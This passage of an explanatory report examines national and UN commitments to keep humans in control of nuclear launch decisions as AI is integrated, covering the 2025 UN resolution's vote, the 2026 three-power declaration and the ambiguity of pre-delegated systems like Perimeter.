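Several nuclear powers have said that people will stay in charge. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a longer-standing policy of keeping people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The French and British wording is broader because it also covers the information leaders act on, which is where the 1979 failure occurred.

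Both statements appear in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted on December 1, 2025. It cites no equivalent statement from Russia. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

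According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for the text, 9 voted against it and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

Britain and France voted against the resolution while holding to their own policy, so a vote against it isn't necessarily a vote for automatic launch. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "centralized control over a critical technology", but that objection concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general.

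New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI or human control. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

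On December 4, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

These promises leave open whether a decision made in advance counts as human control. A Soviet leader who activated Perimeter made a decision about using nuclear weapons, and so did Eisenhower when he approved his instructions. Even a version of Perimeter without duty officers might satisfy the November 2024 wording if switching it on counts as the decision. The UN text is stricter but isn't binding.
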